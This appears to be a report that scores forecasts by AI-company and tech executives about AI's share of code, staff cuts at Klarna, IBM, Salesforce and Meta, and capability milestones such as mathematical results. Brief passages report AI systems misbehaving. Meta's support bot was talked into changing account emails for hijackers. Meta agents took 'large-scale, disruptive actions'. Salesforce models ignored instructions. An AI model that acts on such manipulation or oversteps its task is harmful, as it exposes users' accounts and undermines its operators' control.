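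Other statements from Anthropic are consistent with this. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the share at "90%-plus", according to TechSpot, and the company explains that such estimates from its leaders include scripts and experiments. In October Katelyn Lesse, the head of its platform engineering team, said that Claude wrote all of the team's code, according to *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026). The team, which had about 200 people that summer, still designed the systems and checked that Claude's work did what they intended.

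| Reading of the March 2025 forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of all code by September 2025 | No broad measure comes close to 90% | Wrong | More than 3.4 |
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025 | About half of merged code in October 2025, probably about 90% by May 2026 | Late | About 2.4 |
| AI writes 90% of the code on some Anthropic teams by September 2025 | A minority of teams had reached it by October 2025 | On time, or a few weeks late | About 1 |
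| AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026 | 70% to 90% at Anthropic in January 2026 | Cannot be scored ("may") | None |

The best single verdict on Amodei's forecast is "wrong", because he did not limit it to Anthropic. That verdict will probably change to "late" within a few years. Reading it as a claim about only some teams is too generous, because almost any forecast about a company's code could come true if the forecaster could choose the teams afterwards.

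### Why measures of AI's share disagree

Companies keep much of the world's code private, so researchers can't inspect all of it. Instead, they look for AI signatures in public code, use software to recognise AI's style, or ask programmers, and each method measures something different.

The most direct evidence is the signatures that some AI agents leave on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. These agents sign their code changes or the "pull requests" they submit to have those changes accepted into a project. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, and on 30.1% of October's public pull requests in 32 programming languages. The gap is too large for chance to explain in a sample of 1,990, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of projects.

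Both figures are lower bounds, because users can turn signatures off, some ways of merging code delete them, and work done inside a code editor often appears under the programmer's name. The signals also sometimes stop working. Amplifying's weekly count for Jules, a Google agent, fell from 13,700 pull requests in December 2025 to 9 in late November 2026, and its count for GitHub's own Copilot agent fell from 45,000 to 170. Two well-funded products are unlikely to have lost nearly all their use at once, though Amplifying calls the Copilot decline real.

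*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of traces, including the instruction files that programmers write for agents. It examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and 32% to 38% by the end of May. These figures count every project where someone has used an agent even once, so they cannot be compared directly with Amodei's 90%.

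Robbes and colleagues also found that commits made with agents are larger than those that people make alone, so counting commits understates AI's share of lines. If agents made 20% of commits, and their commits were three times as long as people's, they would have written 43% of the lines (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8)).

Classifiers can detect AI-written code that nobody has labelled as such. Nolan describes a study in *Science* that estimated that AI had written about 29% of Python functions by American programmers on GitHub, with lower shares in other countries. The journal published it in January 2026, so the code it examined was older. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. One that detected 80% of AI-written functions but wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones would give an estimate of 42.5% when the true AI share was 50%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates,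 but those may change whenever a new model writes in a different style.

Surveys can cover private code. The software research company DX asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. The average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 (Reock, 2026, *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). Among daily AI users, it was 30.8%.

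DX's figure is an average of developers' answers, which may be misremembered, and it gives each developer equal weight regardless of how much code they merge. Suppose one developer merges 100 lines, 20 of them from AI, and another merges 500, 400 of them from AI. Their answers would be 20% and 80%, which average to 50%, but AI wrote 70% of their combined code. DX's figure may therefore be too low if the heaviest users of AI also produce the most code.

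These differences in method cannot explain the whole gap between Anthropic and everyone else, since even DX's daily users reported less than half of Anthropic's share. Anthropic's engineers had early access to new models, worked for a company that sells a coding agent, and had unusually strong reasons to learn to use it. The number of pull requests signed by Claude Code grew about a hundredfold in the year to November 2026, so AI's share of code elsewhere has probably risen a good deal since the spring. But there is no good estimate of its share of all code in December.

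### How much more software did programmers produce?

AI can write most new code without taking over the work programmers used to do. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's forecast after a year and guessed that AI might already be generating more than 90% of new lines, but largely for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write 100 lines as before and AI adds 900, AI has written 90% of the code but replaced none of their work.

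Anthropic gives an example of such extra work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, so presumably nobody would have done it.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI had increased their output about fourfold, which Anthropic thinks was also somewhat too high. In October 2025, Greenblatt had guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that the quality of merged code would have to fall a lot for the gain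 to be that small, and expected productivity to rise at least fourfold.

The quality of merged code does not seem to have fallen sharply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees' output rose as they adopted AI tools. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), adds that the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those who adopted them first may have differed in other ways.

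Low deletion rates do not prove quality either, because people may not bother to remove useless code that causes little trouble. Outside Anthropic, a project's acceptance of an agent's code may be even weaker evidence of quality. Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests by agents from August 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten GitHub stars. For 56% of the pull requests, no person other than the author had reviewed the code.

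Writing code, even good code, is only part of making software, much as reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. If programmers spend a third of their time writing code and AI reduces that to nothing, they can finish only 1.5 times as many projects unless the rest of the work also speeds up. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. By August 2026 its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

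In November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and had contributed to faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But a company can also launch models more often by making each improvement smaller, so launch frequency is a weak measure of how much more its programmers achieve.

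### Writing code and deciding what to write

People have handed over the writing of code more readily than the decisions about what to build. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when a task was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

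At Anthropic, Claude "led" about 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while a person gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment more directly. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model won 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 51% for the best model the previous November. In 127 other moments, when the researchers had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20%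 of the time. AI could therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes, but these results do not show that it could replace their judgment.

### Forecasts about engineers

Several executives made broader forecasts about what programmers do:

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The industry's job is to make technology so that nobody has to program | Capability | People can order simple programs in plain language | Cannot be scored (a goal with no date) | None |
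| June 2024 | Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | In 24 months "or some amount of time", most developers may not be coding | Deployment | Developers in DX's survey credited AI with 27% of their merged code in early 2026 | Cannot be scored (no firm date) | None |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | An AI agent will match a good mid-level engineer in 2025 | Capability | Probably true by mid-2026 | Late | About 1.4 |
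| March 2025 | Arvind Krishna, IBM | AI could write 20% to 30% of code, not 90% | Deployment | Close to DX's figures for late 2025 and early 2026, far too low for Anthropic | Cannot be scored (no date) | None |
| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do in six to twelve months | Capability | Deadline in January 2027 | Still open | None yet |
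| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic | Most of the industry will have AI shares like Anthropic's "in the coming months" | Deployment | DX's average was 27.4% that quarter | Cannot be scored (no deadline) | None |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude's code will be better than its engineers' code "within the year" | Capability | Roughly equal in mid-2026, by many employees' judgment | Still open | None yet |

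Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued at a summit in Dubai that everyone could now program in ordinary language. This has come true for simple programs. But his phrase "nobody has to program" could mean that an amateur can make a small website or that a bank can replace its payment system without programmers, and he did not specify which.

Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, made the forecast in an internal talk that Business Insider reported from a leaked recording. The forecast can't be scored because he gave the timeframe as 24 months "or some amount of time." If he had said only 24 months, he would probably have been wrong, since people still wrote most of the merged code in DX's survey a few months before that deadline.

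Zuckerberg's forecast is easier to test, because Anthropic describes how an engineer's work changes with experience. New engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified. More experienced engineers are given a goal and work out the method, which a good mid-level engineer should be able to do. The most senior engineers decide which goals are worth pursuing. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, up from about 26% six months earlier. Many employees also thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

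The best verdict on Zuckerberg's forecast is therefore "late", although the evidence comes from one company and a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded. Zuckerberg had mentioned problem-solving as well as coding, and the results for open-ended tasks are a better test of problem-solving. A grader who looked only at short, well-specified coding tasks could reasonably judge the forecast on time.

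At Amodei's deadline, Krishna's estimate was much closer than Amodei's for the industry as a whole. But Krishna also argued that many programming tasks were unsuitable for AI, and Anthropic's experience is strong evidence against a general ceiling of 30%.

### Wrong, or only early?

The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from almost nothing to a large majority, as Amodei had predicted, but with a delay of less than a year. His forecast was much better than Elon Musk's early ones for self-driving cars.

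The size of the error for code in general is still unknown. DX's average rose by 5.4 percentage points in one quarter. At that pace it would not reach 90% until early 2029, giving Amodei's six-month forecast a stretch factor of about 8. But adoption could easily speed up. Reock suggests that most teams had not yet changed their habits to take advantage of the much better models released in late 2025. If so, the models improved about as fast as Amodei expected, and he was wrong mainly about how quickly other companies would change how they worked.

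Amodei's January 2026 forecast is more ambitious because it covers what engineers do besides writing code. He made it in an interview with *The Economist* at Davos and said he was unsure how fast the change would come, according to Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers in 6 to 12 Months*. Nolan describes it as a forecast that AI would handle most or all of the work from start to finish. In August 2026, Claude was still not doing any of Anthropic's measured research and development fully autonomously. This is evidence against the forecast as Nolan describes it, but not proof, because AI research may be harder to automate than most software engineering.

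A fair test would take a random sample of jobs from many software companies, including vague requests and work on old systems that few people understand. AI would have to find out what the customer needed, write and test the program, release it and deal with any faults, all without a person correcting it. Experienced engineers would then compare the results with their colleagues' work without knowing which was which. AI might already pass on most of the small jobs. It will probably fail on most of the work if jobs are weighted by the time an engineer would spend on them, since long projects involve far more of the planning decisions that people still usually make.

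## Did office and customer service work go as chief executives predicted?

Klarna and Meta have both cut staff since announcing ambitious plans for AI, but both were disappointed by some of the AI's work. Chief executives who forecast fewer office staff can make that happen by not hiring, an advantage they lack when they forecast driverless cars. A company that lets AI answer its customers may not learn for months that the answers were poor, whereas programmers can often find out within minutes whether AI-written code runs. Most forecasts about white-collar work across the economy are for dates between 2027 and 2030.

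The table covers executives' forecasts about their own companies:

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Arvind Krishna, IBM | AI and automation could replace 30% of about 26,000 back-office posts over five years | Displacement | A few hundred posts gone by October 2023 | Still open |
| August 2024 | Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna | About 2,000 employees | Displacement | Under 3,000 in February 2026 | Cannot be scored (no deadline) |
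| January 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI "starts to dramatically change the way that we work" in 2026 | Deployment | More code, but few extra features for users | Cannot be scored (too vague) |
| February 2026 | Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna | Fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs | Displacement | Deadline ahead | Still open |
| July 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Benefits from AI agents within three to six months | Capability | Deadline in January 2027 | Cannot be scored (no measure of benefit) |

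### Klarna shrinks, then hires a few people back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made some of the boldest early claims about customer service. It announced in a press release on 27 February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month (Klarna, 2024). These made up two-thirds of the company's customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, matched the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes instead of 11.

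Seven hundred people working 160 hours a month would have had under three minutes for each of those conversations, unless they handled several at once. Many of the questions were therefore probably simple, and people also answer simple questions quickly. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites a test by the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the assistant recited Klarna's documents accurately but soon passed him to a person.

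Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, froze hiring in late 2023. In August 2024 he said the company was considering a workforce of about 2,000 but didn't want to set a deadline, according to CX Today's *Klarna is All in on AI, Plans to Slash Workforce in Half*. By December the staff had shrunk by 22% to 3,500, mostly through attrition, Fortune (2024) reported.

Klarna's chief executive finally gave a date in February 2026. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that he expected the staff to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 through "natural attrition" of about 20% a year. If Klarna replaced nobody, the staff would fall to 2,400 after one year and 1,920 after two. The forecast could therefore come true by early 2028 even if AI did not improve.

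In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The new hiring began with two freelance agents, and Klarna still did not replace most employees who left, though many people took his comments as a full retreat from AI.

Klarna's employee numbers are also a poor measure of how far it has automated customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was still using "the few thousand human agents" of outside contractors in May 2025. These agents are not on Klarna's payroll, so their number could rise or fall by hundreds without changing the figure that Siemiatkowski forecast. Computer Weekly later reported that the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, which would be a minority of the customer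 service work if the number of contractors' agents had stayed the same.

### IBM's 7,800 posts

Krishna was one of the first heads of a large company to forecast how many jobs would be lost to AI. Ford (2023), in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, reports that IBM planned to slow or suspend hiring in functions such as human resources, which employed about 26,000 people who did not deal with customers. Krishna said he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years, or about 7,800 jobs by May 2028. Some of those jobs would disappear when the people in them left, according to Axios' *IBM CEO among the first major executives to say they'll replace jobs* (2023).

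Five months later, according to Confino (2023), Krishna said that IBM had phased out a few hundred human resources posts over three to four years and added about 8,000 in software engineering and sales. Most of that period came before the forecast, so those cuts count little towards the 7,800. To meet the forecast, IBM would have to remove an average of 1,560 posts a year, more than ten times the rate at which it had been phasing out human resources posts.

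That is still only 6% of the original 26,000 each year, and ordinary turnover at most large companies is higher, so IBM can probably reach the number if it wants to. To show that AI and automation replaced the workers, it would also need evidence that it had not moved the jobs to contractors or countries with lower wages, and that employees with questions about pay or leave got help as good as before.

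### Did Salesforce lay off 4,000 people?

In a July interview with Fortune (2025), Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, complained of "scary narratives" from executives about AI layoffs and said that AI had reduced the company's support costs by 17%. Weeks later he told a podcast that AI agents had let Salesforce cut its support workforce by almost half, or about 4,000 people, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. This was a claim about the past, so this report gives it no verdict, but Salesforce has published more than most companies about how its AI performed.

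Salesforce later denied laying off 4,000 people, telling IT Brief New Zealand that it had moved the roles to other work, mainly sales. Yet in September 2025 it had mentioned redeploying only hundreds of people, according to *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025). Both statements may be true if Salesforce closed support posts as people left and then opened posts in sales, but then many of the new salespeople were not former support agents.

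Quality seems to have held up better at Salesforce than at Klarna. Benioff said that AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Salesforce reports that the AI resolved 63% of its conversations. According to CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*, the AI had handled four million inquiries after 15 months and was handling twice as many as people were.

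However, the AI and the human agents were probably not answering the same questions. Suppose the AI handles 100 inquiries and resolves 63, while human agents handle 50. If the 37 customers the AI couldn't help all go on to a human agent, they make up about three-quarters of the human agents' inquiries. Equal satisfaction scores would then be a better result for the human agents, because most of their customers would have harder problems and would already have failed to get an answer once.

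Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* reported that some of the company's own executives had become less confident in the technology. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, who said that everyone there had been more confident in the models a year earlier. Salesforce replied that its confidence had grown. The models sometimes ignored instructions or lost track of their task when customers asked distracting questions, so the company began to rely more on fixed rules. Support questions that fixed rules can handle need little judgment.

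### Meta cancels its second wave of layoffs

Zuckerberg's public forecast for 2026, which he gave to investors in January, was very vague (Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026)). That month, he and his senior team privately made a more specific plan, which Reuters uncovered in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of people would supervise the agents. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with waves of layoffs in May and November.

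On 20 May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff. The night before, Zuckerberg had called off planning for the November layoffs. Meta moved another 7,000 people to AI work that week (The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*). The company confirmed to Reuters the 60% figure for job cuts, but said that it applied only to scenarios for certain teams and that moving people to other jobs had always been an option (Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*).

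Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, but he had good reason to, judging by Meta's internal data. Changes to the company's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. In June hackers took over well-known Instagram accounts, including one that belonged to the Obama White House, by asking Meta's AI support bot to change the email addresses attached to them. A human agent would probably have asked for proof of identity first.

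AI agents may not be the only cause of the incidents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that at about the time of the layoffs, Meta reassigned another 20% to 30% of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams to label AI training data. Losing that many experienced people would cause trouble at any company. Still, an internal post in April, before the layoffs, described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

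In July Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not improved as fast as he had expected over the previous four months, but he still expected benefits within three to six months. If features for users began to catch up with the growth in code, that would be a sign of progress, but The Next Web notes that Meta has stopped publishing that comparison.

### Why a layoff is weak evidence of automation

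A company may lay off workers to help pay for AI, even if AI isn't doing their work. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could lay off 20% of its staff* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to cut jobs partly to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, which will be at least $130 billion this year.

Executives may also prefer to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. Investors would rather hear that a company has automated its work than that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. Salesforce has another reason to credit AI, because it sells the software that Benioff said produced the savings.

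Some job cuts happened too early for AI to have caused them. Munis reports that Klarna's workforce has more than halved since 2022, when it had over 7,000 people. But Klarna laid off about 700 of them that year, before its AI assistant existed, and TechRadar notes that the layoff was unrelated to the assistant.

Layoff counts can also miss real automation. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, found that American employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million cuts they announced in 2025. The AI total would leave out jobs that Klarna eliminated by not replacing people who left, but it would include layoffs that a company made in the hope that AI would one day do the work.

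A better measure is how many hours of human work, including contractors' hours, a company needs to handle the same mix of cases to the same standard. None of the four companies has published this figure. Salesforce comes closest for customer service, but it would still have to compare its AI and human agents on similar questions.

### Do executives forecast better when they control the outcome?

Executives who forecast the size of their own staff know the budget and can approve or refuse each new post, which is a good reason to expect their forecasts to be more accurate. Waymo's short-term forecasts of where it would open also concerned its own decisions, and they did well. But no clear, dated staffing forecast in the table has reached its deadline, so we can't calculate a success rate yet. Klarna seems very likely to meet its target. IBM could meet its target too, but there is little sign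 of that in Krishna's early figures.

Zuckerberg could order layoffs at Meta, but he could not guarantee that its agents would become more useful. Improving them also required help from the employees he might replace. Meta had begun recording US employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train agents to use computers, but it paused the programme in June after staff protested that they were training their replacements. The share of employees with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55%.

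A successful forecast is also less informative when the forecaster controls the outcome. If Siemiatkowski stops hiring because he expects AI to do the work, Klarna's staff will shrink whether or not he is right about AI. If he is wrong, service will get worse, as it did in 2025. Meta's content moderation may be another case. Harrison Dupré reports that one Meta insider, who called the change to AI "a mess", repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about an issue and found that they no longer existed.

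Many executives seem to act on such expectations before they have good evidence. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return.

Klarna's forecast was only partly self-fulfilling, because a company that had cut staff it still needed would probably have struggled to grow. Klarna handled nearly $33 billion of transactions in one quarter with fewer than 3,000 employees, according to Computer Weekly, and AI probably made some of that possible. At the 2030 deadline, a grader should therefore judge the number of staff separately from whether AI does their work as well as they did, and should count complaints, repeat inquiries and the contractors' agents.

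### Forecasts for the whole economy

No executive controls white-collar employment in general. Three senior figures at AI companies have nevertheless made dated forecasts about it:

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Deployment | Agents wrote code and answered customers at some companies in 2025 | Cannot be scored ("may") |
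| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, with unemployment of 10% to 20% | Displacement | Deadline in May 2030 | Still open |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months | Capability or deployment | Deadline in August 2027 | Still open |

Altman's forecast looks good if read without its "may". Salesforce's agents were answering customers in early 2025, and coding agents began to do a good deal of paid work that year. Agents clearly changed output "materially" in Salesforce's support department, but most businesses had hardly started to use them.

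Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was talking about the work of people such as lawyers and accountants. His forecast will very probably fail as a claim about ordinary use. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and only 16% used it daily. These figures include people who don't work in offices, but full automation of most white-collar tasks by August would require an extraordinary change in habits. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, only a quarter of US businesses use AI.

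The forecast is more likely to be right as a claim about what AI can do, because AI may be able to do many tasks that firms have not yet given it. A test of that claim would have to measure how often experts accept AI's work without correcting it, on a random sample of real assignments. Surveys of profits cannot settle the question, because a firm may use a capable system badly, but they do show that the economic effect is still limited. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

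Amodei's forecast has two parts, and one could come true without the other. For example, half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed well below 10% because young people found other work. The jobs did not disappear in the first year, but this is only weak evidence against his forecast. If he had thought every date from May 2026 to May 2030 equally likely, he would have given about a 15% chance of the jobs disappearing before December 2026.

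Young workers' employment is the best place to look for an early effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. A company that stopped hiring would produce this pattern without laying anyone off. iKang similarly preferred experienced radiologists.

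AI may not explain the whole fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The study adjusts for problems that affect everyone at a company, but a company that needs to save money may cut junior hiring first for reasons unrelated to AI. The fall also began before AI agents could do much office work on their own.

Even if AI caused the entire fall, for Amodei's forecast to come true the fall would have to be nearly four times as large and extend across all entry-level office work, not only the most exposed occupations. Such a loss by May 2030 is possible, because agents have improved greatly since the study and employers can cut hiring much faster than they can retrain experienced staff. But most companies would have to do within three and a half years what Klarna has done only in part and Meta gave up halfway.

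## What have lab leaders forecast about capability and safety milestones, and what came true?

Lab leaders should find it easier to forecast what AI will be able to do than whether it will replace office workers, which also depends on employers. They choose what to train and see the results before anyone else. Two of their capability forecasts had 2026 deadlines, and both came true, although OpenAI graded one of them itself. Elon Musk's earlier dates for superhuman AI were wrong. Lab leaders have also warned of dangers, usually in terms too hedged to score, and have set dates for solving safety problems. None of those dates has arrived, but the nearest will be very hard to meet.

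### Forecasts of general ability

Several of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Elon Musk | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | Superhuman in places, not in general | Wrong | More than 1.2 |
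| May 2022 | Elon Musk | AGI most likely by 2029 | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Still behind radiologists on hard scans in 2026 | Wrong | More than 1.5 |
| March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human abilities in five to ten years | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |
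| March 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Some parts of the definition met | Still open | None yet |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI that can figure out novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | AI settled famous open problems in mathematics | On time | 0.6 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An AI research intern by September 2026 | Achieved, by OpenAI's own measurements | On time | 0.9 |
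| October 2025 | OpenAI | A true automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human no later than 2027 | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |

### Novel insights in mathematics

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". *Thanks For the Memos*, a commentary on the essay, pointed out that much depends on what counts as a novel insight. By a low standard, the forecast had come true before Altman made it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system could multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

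A fairer test is whether AI can answer a question that experts have tried to settle for decades. AI passed it in May 2026 with a problem about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 include four such pairs, and squashing the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

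On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles an even older question, the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, for example by stretching or turning them. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator maps at least one direction into itself. In an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, an operator may have no such direction, and the problem asks whether it must still map some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

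Both results are counterexamples, so it matters whether a computer could have found them by trying enormous numbers of cases without any insight. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, considered this question for another AI result of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Blind search would be even less promising for the Hilbert space result, because there are infinitely many possible operators.

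Altman's forecast therefore came true seven months before its deadline. It was also a real forecast, because by writing "likely" he gave it more than an even chance. The essay's next sentence was weaker, because Altman wrote only that 2027 "may" bring robots capable of real-world tasks, and robots in car factories have done such tasks for decades.

Amodei (2023) had made a similar forecast much earlier, telling the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that in two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across broad areas of science and engineering. He based this on a simple extrapolation of three trends: companies were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these gives growth of roughly 6 to 20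 times a year. The forecast can't be scored because of the word "may", and mathematics is only one field, but the general direction was right.

### An intern by September

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI presented two goals for automating its own research. It was "aiming" for an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information took the statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as a "very specific prediction" that OpenAI would have both systems by those dates, so both goals count as forecasts.

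OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal, the intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day. For every eight-hour day that people worked, agents ran for about 25 hours.

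The agents' running time shows that researchers find them useful, but it doesn't measure the quality of the research. OpenAI has more relevant evidence from an AI classifier that judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

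This does not disprove the claim, because human interns need correcting too. The more serious problem is that OpenAI both chose the definition and measured the result. The forecast counts as on time, but the evidence is weaker than for Altman's forecast, where outsiders could check the proof. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by letting an outside evaluator set research tasks that take a few days and compare agents with human interns who receive the same amount of help.

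The goal for 2028 is much harder. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, but OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output. People at the company still decide which ideas to pursue. An AI intern may not speed up research much overall. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

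### "Powerful AI", clause by clause

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for AI policy, and gave a firmer forecast in its public announcement than in the document itself. It wrote in the announcement, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but in the submission Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

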